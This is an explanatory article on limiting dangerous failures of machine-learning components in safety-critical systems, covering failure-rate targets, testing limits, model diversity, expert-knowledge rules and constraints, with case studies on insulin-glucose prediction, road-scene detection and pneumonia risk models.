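# Using expert knowledge and diverse models to constrain machine learning in safety-critical systems

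## What the two measures are and why they are proposed

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, or cause comparably serious damage. Examples include flight controls, railway signalling, reactor shutdown equipment and radiotherapy machines. When engineers use machine learning in such a system, for example to find obstacles in a camera image, they add an *ML component*, which is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data. They normally freeze the trained model before it goes into service, so that it does not keep learning in use.

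Engineers have two long-standing ways to limit the errors of a machine-learning component. They can build in what experts know about the task, such as the laws of motion or the highest safe dose of a drug. They can also run several different models together, so that one can compensate for another's errors. Either measure may raise average accuracy, or the share of outputs that obey a given rule, without making anyone safer, because a model can improve on common inputs and stay just as bad on the rare ones that lead to accidents. The main question about both measures is therefore whether they lower the rate of dangerous failures.

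### Failure targets

Engineers state targets differently depending on what the system does. Flight controls work continuously and can fail at any moment, so their target is a maximum rate of failure per hour. A protection system sits idle until something else goes wrong, so the useful measure is the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor as an example.

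The best-known aviation figure is 10⁻⁹ per hour, meaning that a catastrophic failure condition should occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the goal for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each condition gets a hundredth of the total. Both inputs are round numbers, but the resulting requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure from just one of the many critical systems on each aircraft. They also note that the requirement, as usually quoted, excluded software faults. The figure is still used. Levy and Perl (2026) cite it for flight control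 in *Bounding the Black Box*, and object that the EU AI Act and the American NIST framework for AI risk set no numerical limit.

*Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, covers protection systems, which respond to a fault in order to prevent a radiological accident. It advises inspectors to look for at least two redundant means of doing the job where the plant needs a failure probability between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ per demand. For some less demanding duties, one good *channel* is enough, meaning one complete path from input to output that could perform the function alone. Multiplying the probability of failure per demand by the frequency of demands gives the accident rate. If a plant needs its shutdown system once in ten years, and the system fails on one demand in 10,000, a fault will go unprotected about once in 100,000 years.

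### Random faults and design faults

Physical failures of hardware are largely random. Parts wear out, break or suffer electromagnetic interference, and two identical computers with separate boxes and power supplies will seldom fail in the same hour. *Redundancy*, the use of multiple units, sometimes identical, for one function, therefore works well against these failures. If each of two units has a one-in-10,000 chance of having failed when needed, and the failures are independent, the chance that both have failed is one in 100 million.

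Software faults are present from the start of a system's life, rather than developing through wear, and cause failures when an input triggers them, as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a study from NASA's Langley Research Center. A second copy of the program has the same fault, receives the same input and gives the same wrong answer. So if the one-in-10,000 failure in the example comes from a design fault, the pair fails as often as a single unit. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) identify this kind of shared failure as a key factor in the North American blackout of 2003, when backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones.

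A program that always does the same thing with the same input can still have a failure probability, because the randomness comes from the inputs it receives. In Butler and Finelli's model, the program receives a stream of inputs from its environment, and some fraction of them trigger its faults. The probability therefore depends on both the program and its environment, so a program that is reliable in one environment may be unreliable in another.

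A trained model's errors are design faults in this sense. Machida observed in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019) that running the same model twice on the same input gains nothing, because both copies make the same error. Models differ from conventional software, though. Their errors come mainly from the training data and the learning algorithm rather than from a programmer's mistakes, and their answers can change with small changes in the input. A model that misses an object in one camera's image may therefore find it in the image from a second camera at another angle.

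A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more channels fail on the same input, for any reason. A *common cause* is a single fault or circumstance that makes several channels fail, such as mislabelled training data that they share or fog in front of every camera.

### What testing can establish

The obvious way to show that a component meets its target is to test it, and the amount of testing follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the component fails on each trial with probability *p*, that the trials are independent, and that they are representative of real use. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

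(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

From *n* failure-free trials alone, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. The same reasoning applies to hours of continuous operation if the failure rate is constant.

| Target | Failure-free evidence needed | Time for one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² per demand | 300 demands | 5 hours, at one demand a minute |
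| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 3 weeks, at one demand a minute |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

A single failure during the run pushes the bound up to about 4.7/*n*, so that the 10⁻⁴ target would take some 47,000 trials.

Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty when they calculated the average wait to see a single failure. For a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the wait is about 1.1 million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies on test at once. They also explained that slower systems are easier to test because they handle fewer inputs in the same operating time. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, and any of them could trigger a failure. If inputs came once a day and a test took a tenth of a second, the wait would fall to 1.3 years, though they thought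 this optimistic because each test of a slow system usually takes longer. Patient testing can therefore demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, but not 10⁻⁹ per hour for a fast control system.

Bayesian statistics does not help much. Littlewood and Strigini modelled an observer who begins with no useful opinion about a program and watches it run for some period without failure. That observer should give even odds that it will run for the same period again before failing, so a thousand hours without failure support only an even chance of another thousand. To claim much more than that, the observer must already have a strong belief about the program before the test, and scientific grounds for that belief.

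Bloomfield and colleagues take the fatality rate for human drivers to be 2 to 3 per billion miles. By the 3/*n* bound, an automated car would have to drive 1 to 1.5 billion miles without a death to show that it is at least as good. They turn to simulation as the practical alternative, but the bound assumes representative trials, and their own tests suggest that this assumption fails easily. In a laboratory, they put a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of an automated golf cart. The cart's object detector often labelled the whole panel a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. This problem had not appeared in the fully virtual simulation.

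A developer therefore has to state the conditions in which the component is meant to work (its *operational design domain*) and draw the trials from those conditions in realistic proportions. It is just as easy to end up with trials that are not independent. For example, consecutive video frames of one empty motorway are so alike that ten thousand of them provide far less evidence than ten thousand independent trials.

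The count of clean trials also applies to only one version of the model, so someone who relies on the test record alone has to start counting again after each retraining. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that classified computer-network sessions as clean or as attacks. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had classified correctly before.

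Other kinds of evidence help less than one would hope. A developer might cite a good track record with the same methods, but Littlewood and Strigini show that, with no prior knowledge, *n* successes in *n* projects justify only a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next will succeed, or about 92% after ten projects. Mathematical proof can establish much about a formal description of a program, but the description may not match the world in which the program runs. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that nobody could validate failure rates near 10⁻⁹ for systems that rely on complex software. Regulators have partly worked around this by prescribing an *assurance level* (the rigour of development and evidence that a standard requires) according to how severe a failure would be.

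### Building in expert knowledge

In older branches of engineering, people do trust new designs before seeing millions of hours of use. Littlewood and Strigini say this is partly because the design methods rest on well-understood theory and partly because engineers can build in a margin, making a structure strong enough for loads heavier than it will ever carry. These margins depend on continuity, meaning that a structure that survives a heavy load will also survive a lighter one. Software generally lacks this property, and a specific combination of ordinary inputs can make it fail.

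An engineer can use physical laws to predict a train's stopping distance from its mass, speed and braking force, without ever having watched that train brake. A model that has learned stopping distances from examples may be more accurate on trains like those in its data, because it picks up effects that the equations leave out. On other trains, nothing ensures that its predictions are consistent with physics. Adding expert knowledge is meant to provide that constraint, and it offers grounds for the strong prior belief that testing cannot supply.

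Engineers add expert knowledge at different places. A *soft constraint* is a preference applied during training, which the finished model may still violate. A *hard constraint* is built into the model's structure or its output step, so every output satisfies it. A *runtime guard* is a separate check that blocks, corrects or replaces the model's output during operation. Researchers also call it a monitor, shield, checker or safety cage.

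All of these depend on the knowledge being correct and sufficient. If it is wrong, a hard constraint will impose the mistake on every output. A subtler problem is that correct knowledge may not be sufficient. The golf cart had a sensible rule to brake if something came within the safety distance, and a laser range-finder to enforce that rule in the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the range-finder sometimes failed to detect an obstacle there or measured the distance poorly. A system can follow a correct rule and still hit an obstacle that its sensors have missed.

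### Running different models

*Diversity* is deliberate difference between channels, intended to keep them from failing on the same inputs. In software the idea goes back to N-version programming, which Avizienis and Chen defined in 1977 as "the independent generation of N ≥ 2 functionally equivalent programs from the same initial specification" (quoted in Machida). Several teams work from one specification without consulting each other, and all their programs run in the finished system. A *voter* is the rule or device that turns the channels' outputs into one, for instance by majority. If the specification is wrong, all the teams will implement the error.

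Diversity requires at least that the teams developing each version work separately. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes this from *forced diversity*, in which the project prescribes different methods or designs for each version. For ML components, the project can also prescribe different training data, model types and sensors. Machida's proposal applies the same scheme to separately trained models instead of separately written programs, and adds the option of giving each model different input from the same scene.

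Using several versions of a program could greatly reduce the testing needed to support a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a control program, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any execution, in a system that fails only when at least two versions fail on the same execution. If the versions fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour at one execution a second. Under the 3/*n* bound, each version needs 3 million trials without a failure, which takes about five weeks at that speed. Testing the whole system directly to 10⁻⁸ per hour would take more than 30,000 years.

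This result depends on the assumption that failures are independent. Without it, Butler and Finelli can say only that the failure probability for that hour is between zero and about 10⁻². Experiments from the 1980s onwards showed that programs written by separate teams do not necessarily fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Overlapping training data is another reason models can make the same mistakes.

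A measure of diversity therefore has to show whether the models fail on different inputs, which cannot be determined from how good each one is. Popov and colleagues give the example of two programs that each fail on one demand in 10,000, in a system that fails only if both do. The system might fail on one demand in 10 million, or on one in 10,000, in which case the second program has not made it more reliable.

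## Writing expert knowledge down as requirements and checking a model against it

Most expert knowledge is too imprecise for a computer to use. A doctor knows that insulin lowers blood sugar, but to test a model against that knowledge, engineers must specify which input is the insulin dose, what range of doses to try and what counts as a failure. Making the knowledge this precise is worthwhile even if nobody builds it into the model, because engineers can use it to check an existing model.

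### From a hazard to a checkable rule

The procedure starts from a hazard, so that the rules concern errors that could hurt someone. For example, an *artificial pancreas* measures the blood glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes and controls an insulin pump. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) explain in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* that too much insulin can cause coma or death, and that the commercial devices of the time had no way to raise glucose after an overdose. Some designs use a neural network to predict glucose. If the network predicts that extra insulin will raise glucose, the device may give insulin to someone whose glucose is already too low.

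Engineers then ask experts what must always or never be true of the component for it to avoid the hazard. In this example, more insulin must never raise the predicted glucose, all else being equal. A good interviewer also asks when the expert would expect the opposite, since people tend to leave out exceptions that seem obvious to them. Asking several experts separately before they discuss the question helps prevent the most senior one from deciding the answer for everyone.

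The next step is to write the answer in a form that software can check. Let *f* be the network's prediction and *I* the insulin dose at one moment in the recent past. The rule is then

*f*(*I* + *s*, other inputs) ≤ *f*(*I*, other inputs)

for every increase *s* from 0 to 0.1 units of insulin, and for all values of the other inputs within stated limits. Kushner and colleagues took their limits from physiology. Glucose had to lie between 40 and 400 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), for instance, and could change by at most 25 mg/dL in five minutes.

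Someone who did not write the rule should then review it. Few doctors or driving instructors can review a formula, so it helps to put a plain-language version beside it. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) does this for road scenes, putting the sentence "A traffic light cannot turn left" beside a rule that forbids two labels from occurring together. Only people can judge whether a rule is true, though software can find rules that contradict or duplicate each other.

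Finally, the engineers test the model. They can run it on recorded data and count how often its outputs break the rules. For some rules and models, they can also have a solver search all the permitted inputs for a violation.

### Forms of knowledge

*Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) surveys ways to add prior knowledge to learning systems. It classifies them by where the knowledge comes from, how people represent it and where it enters the learning process. The three sources are science and engineering, everyday knowledge of the world, and the more intuitive knowledge of experienced specialists. The table gives examples of the main forms, adapted from the survey.

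| Form | Example | How to check a model against it |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | A falling object's height follows from its starting height, its starting speed and the time elapsed | Compare the predicted path with the calculated one |
| Inequality | Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum | Look for outputs beyond the limit |
| Monotonic relation | Water deeper in a lake is at least as dense as the water above it | Compare predictions for two depths |
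| Symmetry | An object remains the same object when it moves across an image | Shift the image and compare the answers |
| Logical rule | If an animal is a bird, it has feathers and can fly | Look for forbidden combinations of labels |
| Simulation | Computer-generated traffic scenes in chosen weather and light | Compare the model's answers with the known contents of the scene |

The survey also covers differential equations, probabilities, direct human feedback and *knowledge graphs*, which are networks of concepts joined by relations such as "man wears shirt". Scientific knowledge usually takes the form of equations or simulations. Specialists' intuition more often appears as probabilities or feedback, which leave room for uncertainty.

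Developers can build knowledge into the training data, the model's structure or the learning algorithm, or use it to check the finished model. Most of the papers that von Rueden and colleagues surveyed change the structure or the algorithm, usually to improve performance. Only the checks on finished models aimed mainly at agreement with known facts. Most results in this field are therefore about average accuracy and are only indirectly relevant to dangerous failures.

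### Counting violations in road scenes

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote rules for an existing set of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long, and published the result as *ROAD-R*. People had already drawn a box around each road user or traffic light in the videos and attached labels from a list of 41, covering what it is, what it is doing and where it is. A typical rule is that a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time. Another is that anything labelled as crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist.

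The researchers wrote a set of rules by hand and removed any that followed from the others. They then discarded every rule that the human labels violated anywhere in the videos, which left 243. Of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of 41 labels, these rules permit about 5 million, or one in 440,000. The researchers considered the effort of writing the rules negligible compared with labelling the videos.

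They then tested six detectors trained on the labelled videos without the rules. A detector gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and the label counts if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of the boxes the detectors labelled broke at least one rule, and at 0.9 the share reached 99%. All six detectors sometimes reported a light as both red and green. The most accurate detector (30.8 out of 100 on the standard measure) broke the rules more often than the least accurate (27.6).

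The 90% figure probably sounds worse than it is, because many of the violations may come from boxes with too few labels rather than from contradictions like the red and green light. Two of the rules require every box to contain an agent and every agent except a traffic light to have a location, so a box with no labels breaks both. That is roughly the average number of violations the researchers counted per box.

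The number of rule violations is also a poor measure of danger. A detector that misses a pedestrian draws no box, so it breaks no rule. Giunchiglia and colleagues built a correction step that reduces violations to zero, but it would not correct a red light that the detector labels only as green.

Discarding rules that the labels contradicted also caused a problem, because some of the human labels were wrong and led the researchers to drop the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) mentions a similar case, in which the training data label vehicles as both incoming and outgoing, and argues that any real application would need the rule against this. For a safety-critical system, it would be better to keep the rule and correct the labels.

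### Searching all inputs for a violation

Kushner and colleagues could check their insulin rule more thoroughly because their networks were small and took only 14 numbers as input. These were seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses, at five-minute intervals. The networks used them to predict glucose an hour later. The training data came from fewer than 30 people with type 1 diabetes, who had worn sensors and pumps for an average of 38 days.

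If such a network's inputs include insulin doses but not meals, it may wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose, because people take large doses just before meals and the meals then raise their glucose. The researchers tried to prevent this by leaving out periods in which a meal fell between the inputs and the predicted reading, but meal records are often unreliable.

To check the rule, they gave two copies of a network the same inputs, except that one insulin dose was up to 0.1 units higher in the second copy. A solver then looked for the inputs that made the second copy's prediction exceed the first's by as much as possible. If the second prediction can never exceed the first, the network obeys the rule everywhere within the limits.

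| Model | Typical error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% of the true value | Obeys the insulin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 46 | 63% | No |
| Network with separate first-layer neurons for insulin and glucose | 47 | 62% | No |
| The same, with restricted weights | 46 | 61% | Yes |
| Baseline that repeats the current reading | 56 | 58% | Yes, trivially |

In the worst cases, an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised the predicted glucose by almost 25 mg/dL. Some of the solver's examples were unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the search with 10,800 glucose histories from real patients, letting the solver choose only the insulin doses. The violations were nearly as large. One real history shows the hazard the rule was meant to exclude. Glucose fell from 81 to 43 mg/dL in half an hour, well below 70, the threshold doctors use for low glucose. The network predicted 181 mg/dL an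 hour later, and 208 if one earlier dose had been 0.1 units larger.

Violations were much larger at low and normal glucose levels than at high ones. Only 6% of the training readings were low, so mistakes on those readings barely affect an average accuracy score.

The researchers repaired the network by restricting its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one neuron affects the next. Weights leading from insulin could not be positive, and later weights on the same paths could not be negative. During training, the researchers reset any weight that broke these limits to zero. More insulin could then never raise the prediction, and accuracy barely fell. Separating the insulin and glucose neurons to imitate how physiological models treat insulin had not been enough by itself.

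However, a model can obey the rule without accounting for insulin at all. The baseline in the table does this, and a controller that relied on it would predict no effect from any dose. A second rule would have to set a minimum effect to exclude such models. The researchers tested only the predictions and did not connect the networks to a controller, so the study does not show how many dangerous doses the repair would prevent.

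Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a larger model in a follow-up, *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics*. They built simulated versions of 394 real people, starting from one general model made of ten small networks. Each network corresponds to an equation in an established account of how the body handles insulin, glucose or food. The equations show whether each output should rise or fall with each input. Two networks passed every check, and the others broke a rule by very small amounts, at most 0.02 mg/dL for blood glucose.

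To match each person, the researchers then added another network that learned from that person's data, including heart rate and sleep. They report checks only for the general model without this network, so the complete simulation could still break the rules. Overall, the simulated people spent about as much time with low glucose as the real ones (2.5% against 3.0%). Around meals, the figures were 1.9% for the simulated people and 3.4% for the real ones, too large a gap to pass the researchers' own equivalence test. Someone using the simulation to try out insulin doses would see too few episodes of low glucose around meals, which are the ones that matter most.

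Solvers also limit what engineers can check. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) formally checks a glucose predictor against eight written requirements. The network has only eight neurons in each of its two layers because larger networks are harder to verify. Sirman (2026) notes in *Vancomycert*, a case study of automated drug dosing, that current tools accept only properties written as linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. They cannot handle a drug's non-linear behaviour in the body, differences between patients or an unlimited period of treatment. The case study deals with these by adding mathematical proofs about the system around the network.

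### When the data support the wrong rule

Sometimes a model contradicts expert knowledge because it has learned the data correctly. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes an example from the mid-1990s, when a large American project trained models to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One method produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

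Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But a hospital that used the model's prediction to decide whom to admit might send these patients home, and without hospital care their risk is much higher than average.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one set of patients, the best network had a 0.86 chance of giving a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers rejected the networks because, although they knew several ways to correct the asthma error, they could not see what else the networks had learned. For instance, if pregnant women also received especially good care, a network would rate them as low-risk too.

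Caruana and colleagues later returned to data on 14,199 of these patients, 11% of whom had died. Their model adds up separate contributions from each patient characteristic and from some pairs of characteristics, so a doctor can view each contribution as a graph. It scored 0.857 on the same measure, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, and a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to be protective, perhaps for the same reason. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract of a talk on this work, suggests that the 1990s network had probably also learned the chest-pain pattern. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning method had not picked it up. A check against written rules has the same weakness, since it can only find violations of rules that somebody thought to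 write.

An expert can repair the newer model by deleting the contribution from asthma or redrawing its graph. Accuracy on past patients doesn't show whether the repair is right, because those patients received the same intensive care. The repaired model may score worse. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for such edits, reports that accuracy fell by 0.0004 after one change to a pneumonia model.

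Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022) points out in a talk that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care, but a doctor deciding on treatment needs to know what would happen without that care. A written requirement should therefore state the decision the model will support.

### How written knowledge goes wrong

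People forget exceptions when they write rules. Von Rueden and colleagues give "birds can fly" as an example of everyday knowledge, but penguins cannot. Giunchiglia and colleagues deliberately left out the rule that pedestrians cross at crossings, because pedestrians often do not. Even their rule about red and green lights needs care in Britain, where a signal can show a green arrow for one direction while the main light is red. Checking rules against recorded data reveals only the exceptions that occur in the recordings, and 22 videos cannot include every junction.

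Experts also disagree, often about the size of an effect rather than its direction. *Interpretability, Then What?* shows an edit that gives asthma patients an average risk, but notes that one could argue for a higher one. The usual solution is to write down only what everyone accepts, such as "asthma must not lower the predicted risk". Such a rule is easier to defend but excludes fewer bad models, as the glucose baseline showed. If the disagreement affects safety, engineers should record it and use the more cautious value until it is resolved.

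Other knowledge is correct only within a range. The equation for a falling object assumes that air resistance is negligible, so it works for a dropped spanner but not for a sheet of paper. The limits are harder to see in medicine. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues took their physiological equations from a simulator that earlier work had validated against clinical data. When they ran those equations with standard settings for the 394 people in their study, the simulated patients spent 5.9% of the time with low glucose, about twice as much as the real patients did. A network that conformed perfectly to these equations could therefore still be wrong about real patients.

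An engineer can state exactly which insulin and glucose values a rule covers, because these are numbers with units, but nobody can define "pedestrian" in an image as a condition on the brightness of pixels. A solver can check that small changes to the pixels of a given image do not change the model's answer, but without such a definition it cannot search all images that contain a pedestrian. Engineers have to rely on examples that people have labelled, and people disagree about whether to count someone on a scooter, a shop-window dummy or a figure on a poster. In practice, a rule such as "always brake for a pedestrian in the lane" therefore covers only what the detector labels as a pedestrian.

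## Building expert knowledge into training and model structure

Checking a model against written rules reveals violations, but to remove them, engineers have to change how the model learns or how it produces its outputs. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022), a survey, separates methods that add a logical rule to the training objective from methods that build it into the structure of the network. These two categories roughly match soft and hard constraints.

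### Logical rules as penalties

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the *loss*, which measures how far its answers are from the correct ones in the training data. A soft constraint adds a second term:

loss = data error + λ × rule violation

The developer chooses the weight λ. If it is zero, the rule has no effect, and if it is very large, the model may satisfy the rule but fit the data poorly. The developer must also measure the violation with a number that changes gradually with the model's outputs, because training makes small changes to the model's parameters to reduce the loss. A measure that is only true or false doesn't show which small changes would reduce the violation.

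Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat each output as the probability that a label is true. They calculate the chance that labels drawn independently with those probabilities would satisfy the rule, and use its negative logarithm as the penalty:

semantic loss = −ln P(rule satisfied)

Suppose a detector scores a traffic light 0.9 for red and 0.8 for green, and the rule forbids both together. The chance of drawing both is 0.72, so the chance of satisfying the rule is 0.28 and the penalty is 1.27. The penalty drops to 0.09 if the green score falls to 0.1, but it drops about as far if the red score falls to 0.1 instead. The rule therefore doesn't show which label is wrong, and the model has to learn that from the training data.

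For rules about quantities, *DL2* (Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues, 2019) uses a penalty that measures how far the outputs are from compliance, with zero meaning that the rule holds. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) gives the translation, in which *x* ≤ *y* becomes max(*x* − *y*, 0), "and" becomes a sum, and "or" becomes a product. For example, a rule might require braking at 80% of full force or more if an obstacle is closer than 20 m. This is equivalent to "the obstacle is at least 20 m away, or braking is at least 80%". With an obstacle at 15 m and braking at 50%, the penalty is 5 × 30 = 150. With the obstacle at 19.9 m and the same braking, the penalty is only 0.1 × 30 = 3, although the rule is broken just as clearly.

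The penalty in DL2 also depends on how a rule is worded, since repeating a clause doubles its contribution. Semantic loss gives the same result for any two logically equivalent rules, but it requires summing over every permitted combination of labels. Xu, Zhang and colleagues make this faster by compiling the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that the circuit grows exponentially for some rules.

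### What penalties achieve on new inputs

Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested their method on two tasks with demanding rules. In the first, a network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing. The rule required the marked connections to form a path between those points. In the second, the network was given a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and had to predict that person's ranking of four others. The rule required the output to be a proper ranking. The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction, which is possible because every correct answer obeys the rule.

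| Share of test outputs | Paths, no penalty | Paths, with penalty | Rankings, no penalty | Rankings, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the rule | 7.0% | 69.9% | 2.7% | 55.3% |
| Entirely correct | 5.6% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Obey the rule but wrong | 1.4% | 41.4% | 1.7% | 41.7% |

The penalty made the networks far more accurate, though 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings still broke the rule. The last row matters more for safety. Without the penalty, checking that the output was a valid path would have caught nearly all the wrong answers, but with it, four outputs in ten were wrong and would have passed. A system that relied on this check to trigger a fallback would therefore have acted on many more wrong answers with the penalty than without it. These were small networks on deliberately hard puzzles, so the percentages will not carry over to a braking controller, but the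 same problem can arise wherever a penalty removes the visible sign of an error without correcting it.

Penalties help most when labelled data are scarce. On a standard set of handwritten digits, penalising a network for breaking the rule that each image shows exactly one digit raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4% when only 100 images had labels. When all the images had labels, accuracy was 99.3% without the penalty and 99.4% with it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues explain that a network that fits fully labelled data already obeys the rule on those data, so the penalty is almost always zero.

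A penalty of zero in training is weak evidence that the model will avoid violations on new inputs. Training measures violations only at the training examples and adjusts the weights to suit them, so those examples are not a fair sample. The 3/*n* bound applies to fresh examples from the operational design domain, which would be a fair sample.

Averaging the penalty over all inputs adds to the problem, because training then does little to correct rare violations, even large ones. If a model breaks a stopping-distance rule by 30 m on one input in 10,000, the violation adds only 0.003 m to the average penalty.

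### Differential equations as penalties

A *physics-informed neural network* uses the same approach with an equation from physics. The convection equation, for example, describes something that moves along at a constant speed without changing shape, such as a patch of warm water in a pipe. If *u* is the temperature at position *x* and time *t*, and β is the speed of the water, then

∂*u*/∂*t* + β ∂*u*/∂*x* = 0

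The first term is how fast the temperature changes at a fixed point, and the second is how fast it changes along the pipe, multiplied by the speed. The network takes *x* and *t* as inputs and outputs *u*. Software can differentiate the network's output and so compute the left-hand side, called the *residual*, at any point. The loss combines the squared residual at many chosen points with the network's error at the starting time and at the ends of the pipe, so training doesn't require temperature measurements from inside the pipe after the starting time.

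In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) tested this on equations with known solutions. For convection, they started from a sine wave, so the correct answer was the same wave shifted by β*t*, where β is the wave's speed. The network did well at low speeds, but its error approached 100% once β exceeded 10. In one test with a substance that reacts and spreads, the error was 93%. These errors are averages over at least ten runs, and the researchers had tried a wide range of training settings.

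The network was large enough to represent the right answer. Its errors fell by a factor of up to 10 to 100 when the researchers trained it on an easy version of the equation first and gradually raised the speed, or had it learn short stretches of time one after another. They concluded that the penalty itself makes the loss hard to minimise. A smaller λ made training easier, but the solutions did not satisfy the equation.

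Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, dispute this explanation and attribute the failures to rounding. Neural networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. The optimiser most people use for physics-informed networks stops when its changes fall below 10⁻⁷, which is finer than single precision can resolve, so it can stop too early. With β at 50, all 2,000 networks the researchers trained from different random starting points failed. When they continued training a failed network in double precision, the error fell steeply while the loss hardly changed.

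| Equation | Error in single precision | Error in double precision |
|---|---|---|
| Convection | 69% | 0.6% |
| Reaction | 98% | 2.7% |
| Wave | 27% | 0.8% |
| Allen–Cahn (separating substances) | 97% | 1.6% |

If they are right, this failure is easy to fix, at least for textbook equations like these four. Engineering problems have other difficulties. *A Critical Review of Physics-Informed Machine Learning Applications in Subsurface Energy Systems* (2023) lists abrupt fronts, rapid oscillations and several interacting physical processes among the common causes of failure.

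More worrying for safety, the successful networks also went through a phase in which the loss was near zero but the solution was badly wrong. There is also no general threshold below which the loss indicates an accurate solution. In single precision, the basic network had a higher loss on the wave equation than on convection (0.017 against 0.013) but less than half the error. The researchers could see which networks had failed because they had reference solutions, but an engineer without one could not tell from the loss.

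### Whether a learned solver is needed at all

An engineer with a trustworthy reference solution usually got it from a conventional numerical solver, and could often just use that solver. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, note that physics-informed networks are orders of magnitude slower than standard methods when the equation and its starting conditions are fully known. They therefore excluded these networks and reviewed other machine-learning solvers for fluids and related physics, most of which learn from simulation data.

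They found 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard method, usually in speed, and checked whether each comparison was fair. A fair comparison uses an efficient conventional method for the problem and holds either accuracy or running time equal, because a conventional solver can also run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. By these criteria, 60 of the 76 articles (79%) used a weak baseline, two may have done so, and 14 used a strong one. The fairly tested solvers tended to show smaller gains.

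McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with better conventional solvers. In nine cases the better solver was at least 100 times as fast as the original baseline, and in seven it beat the machine-learning solver. They also found signs that researchers under-report negative results.

This evidence is about speed rather than dangerous failures, and it does not directly test whether a physics penalty helps. Still, it suggests that engineers should discount published gains until someone has compared the model with a good conventional solver. The case for using physics-informed networks is stronger when part of the physics is unknown, such as when an engineer wants to infer a missing coefficient from measurements. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge some success on such problems, although the networks do not seem to outperform the alternatives.

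### Structures that cannot break a rule

The glucose network whose weights were restricted to satisfy its insulin rule is an example of a *monotonic network*, whose output can move in only one direction as a given input rises. Each neuron passes the weighted sum of its inputs through a fixed curve, which must also never fall. With both restrictions, the network satisfies the rule for every possible input, so there is no need to search for violations.

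Requiring non-negative weights can make the model worse if the activation curve is poorly chosen. The most common curve outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged. If all the weights are non-negative, a network using this curve can represent only relationships that keep the same slope or get steeper, so it could not represent a drug whose effect levels off at high doses. An S-shaped curve avoids this problem.

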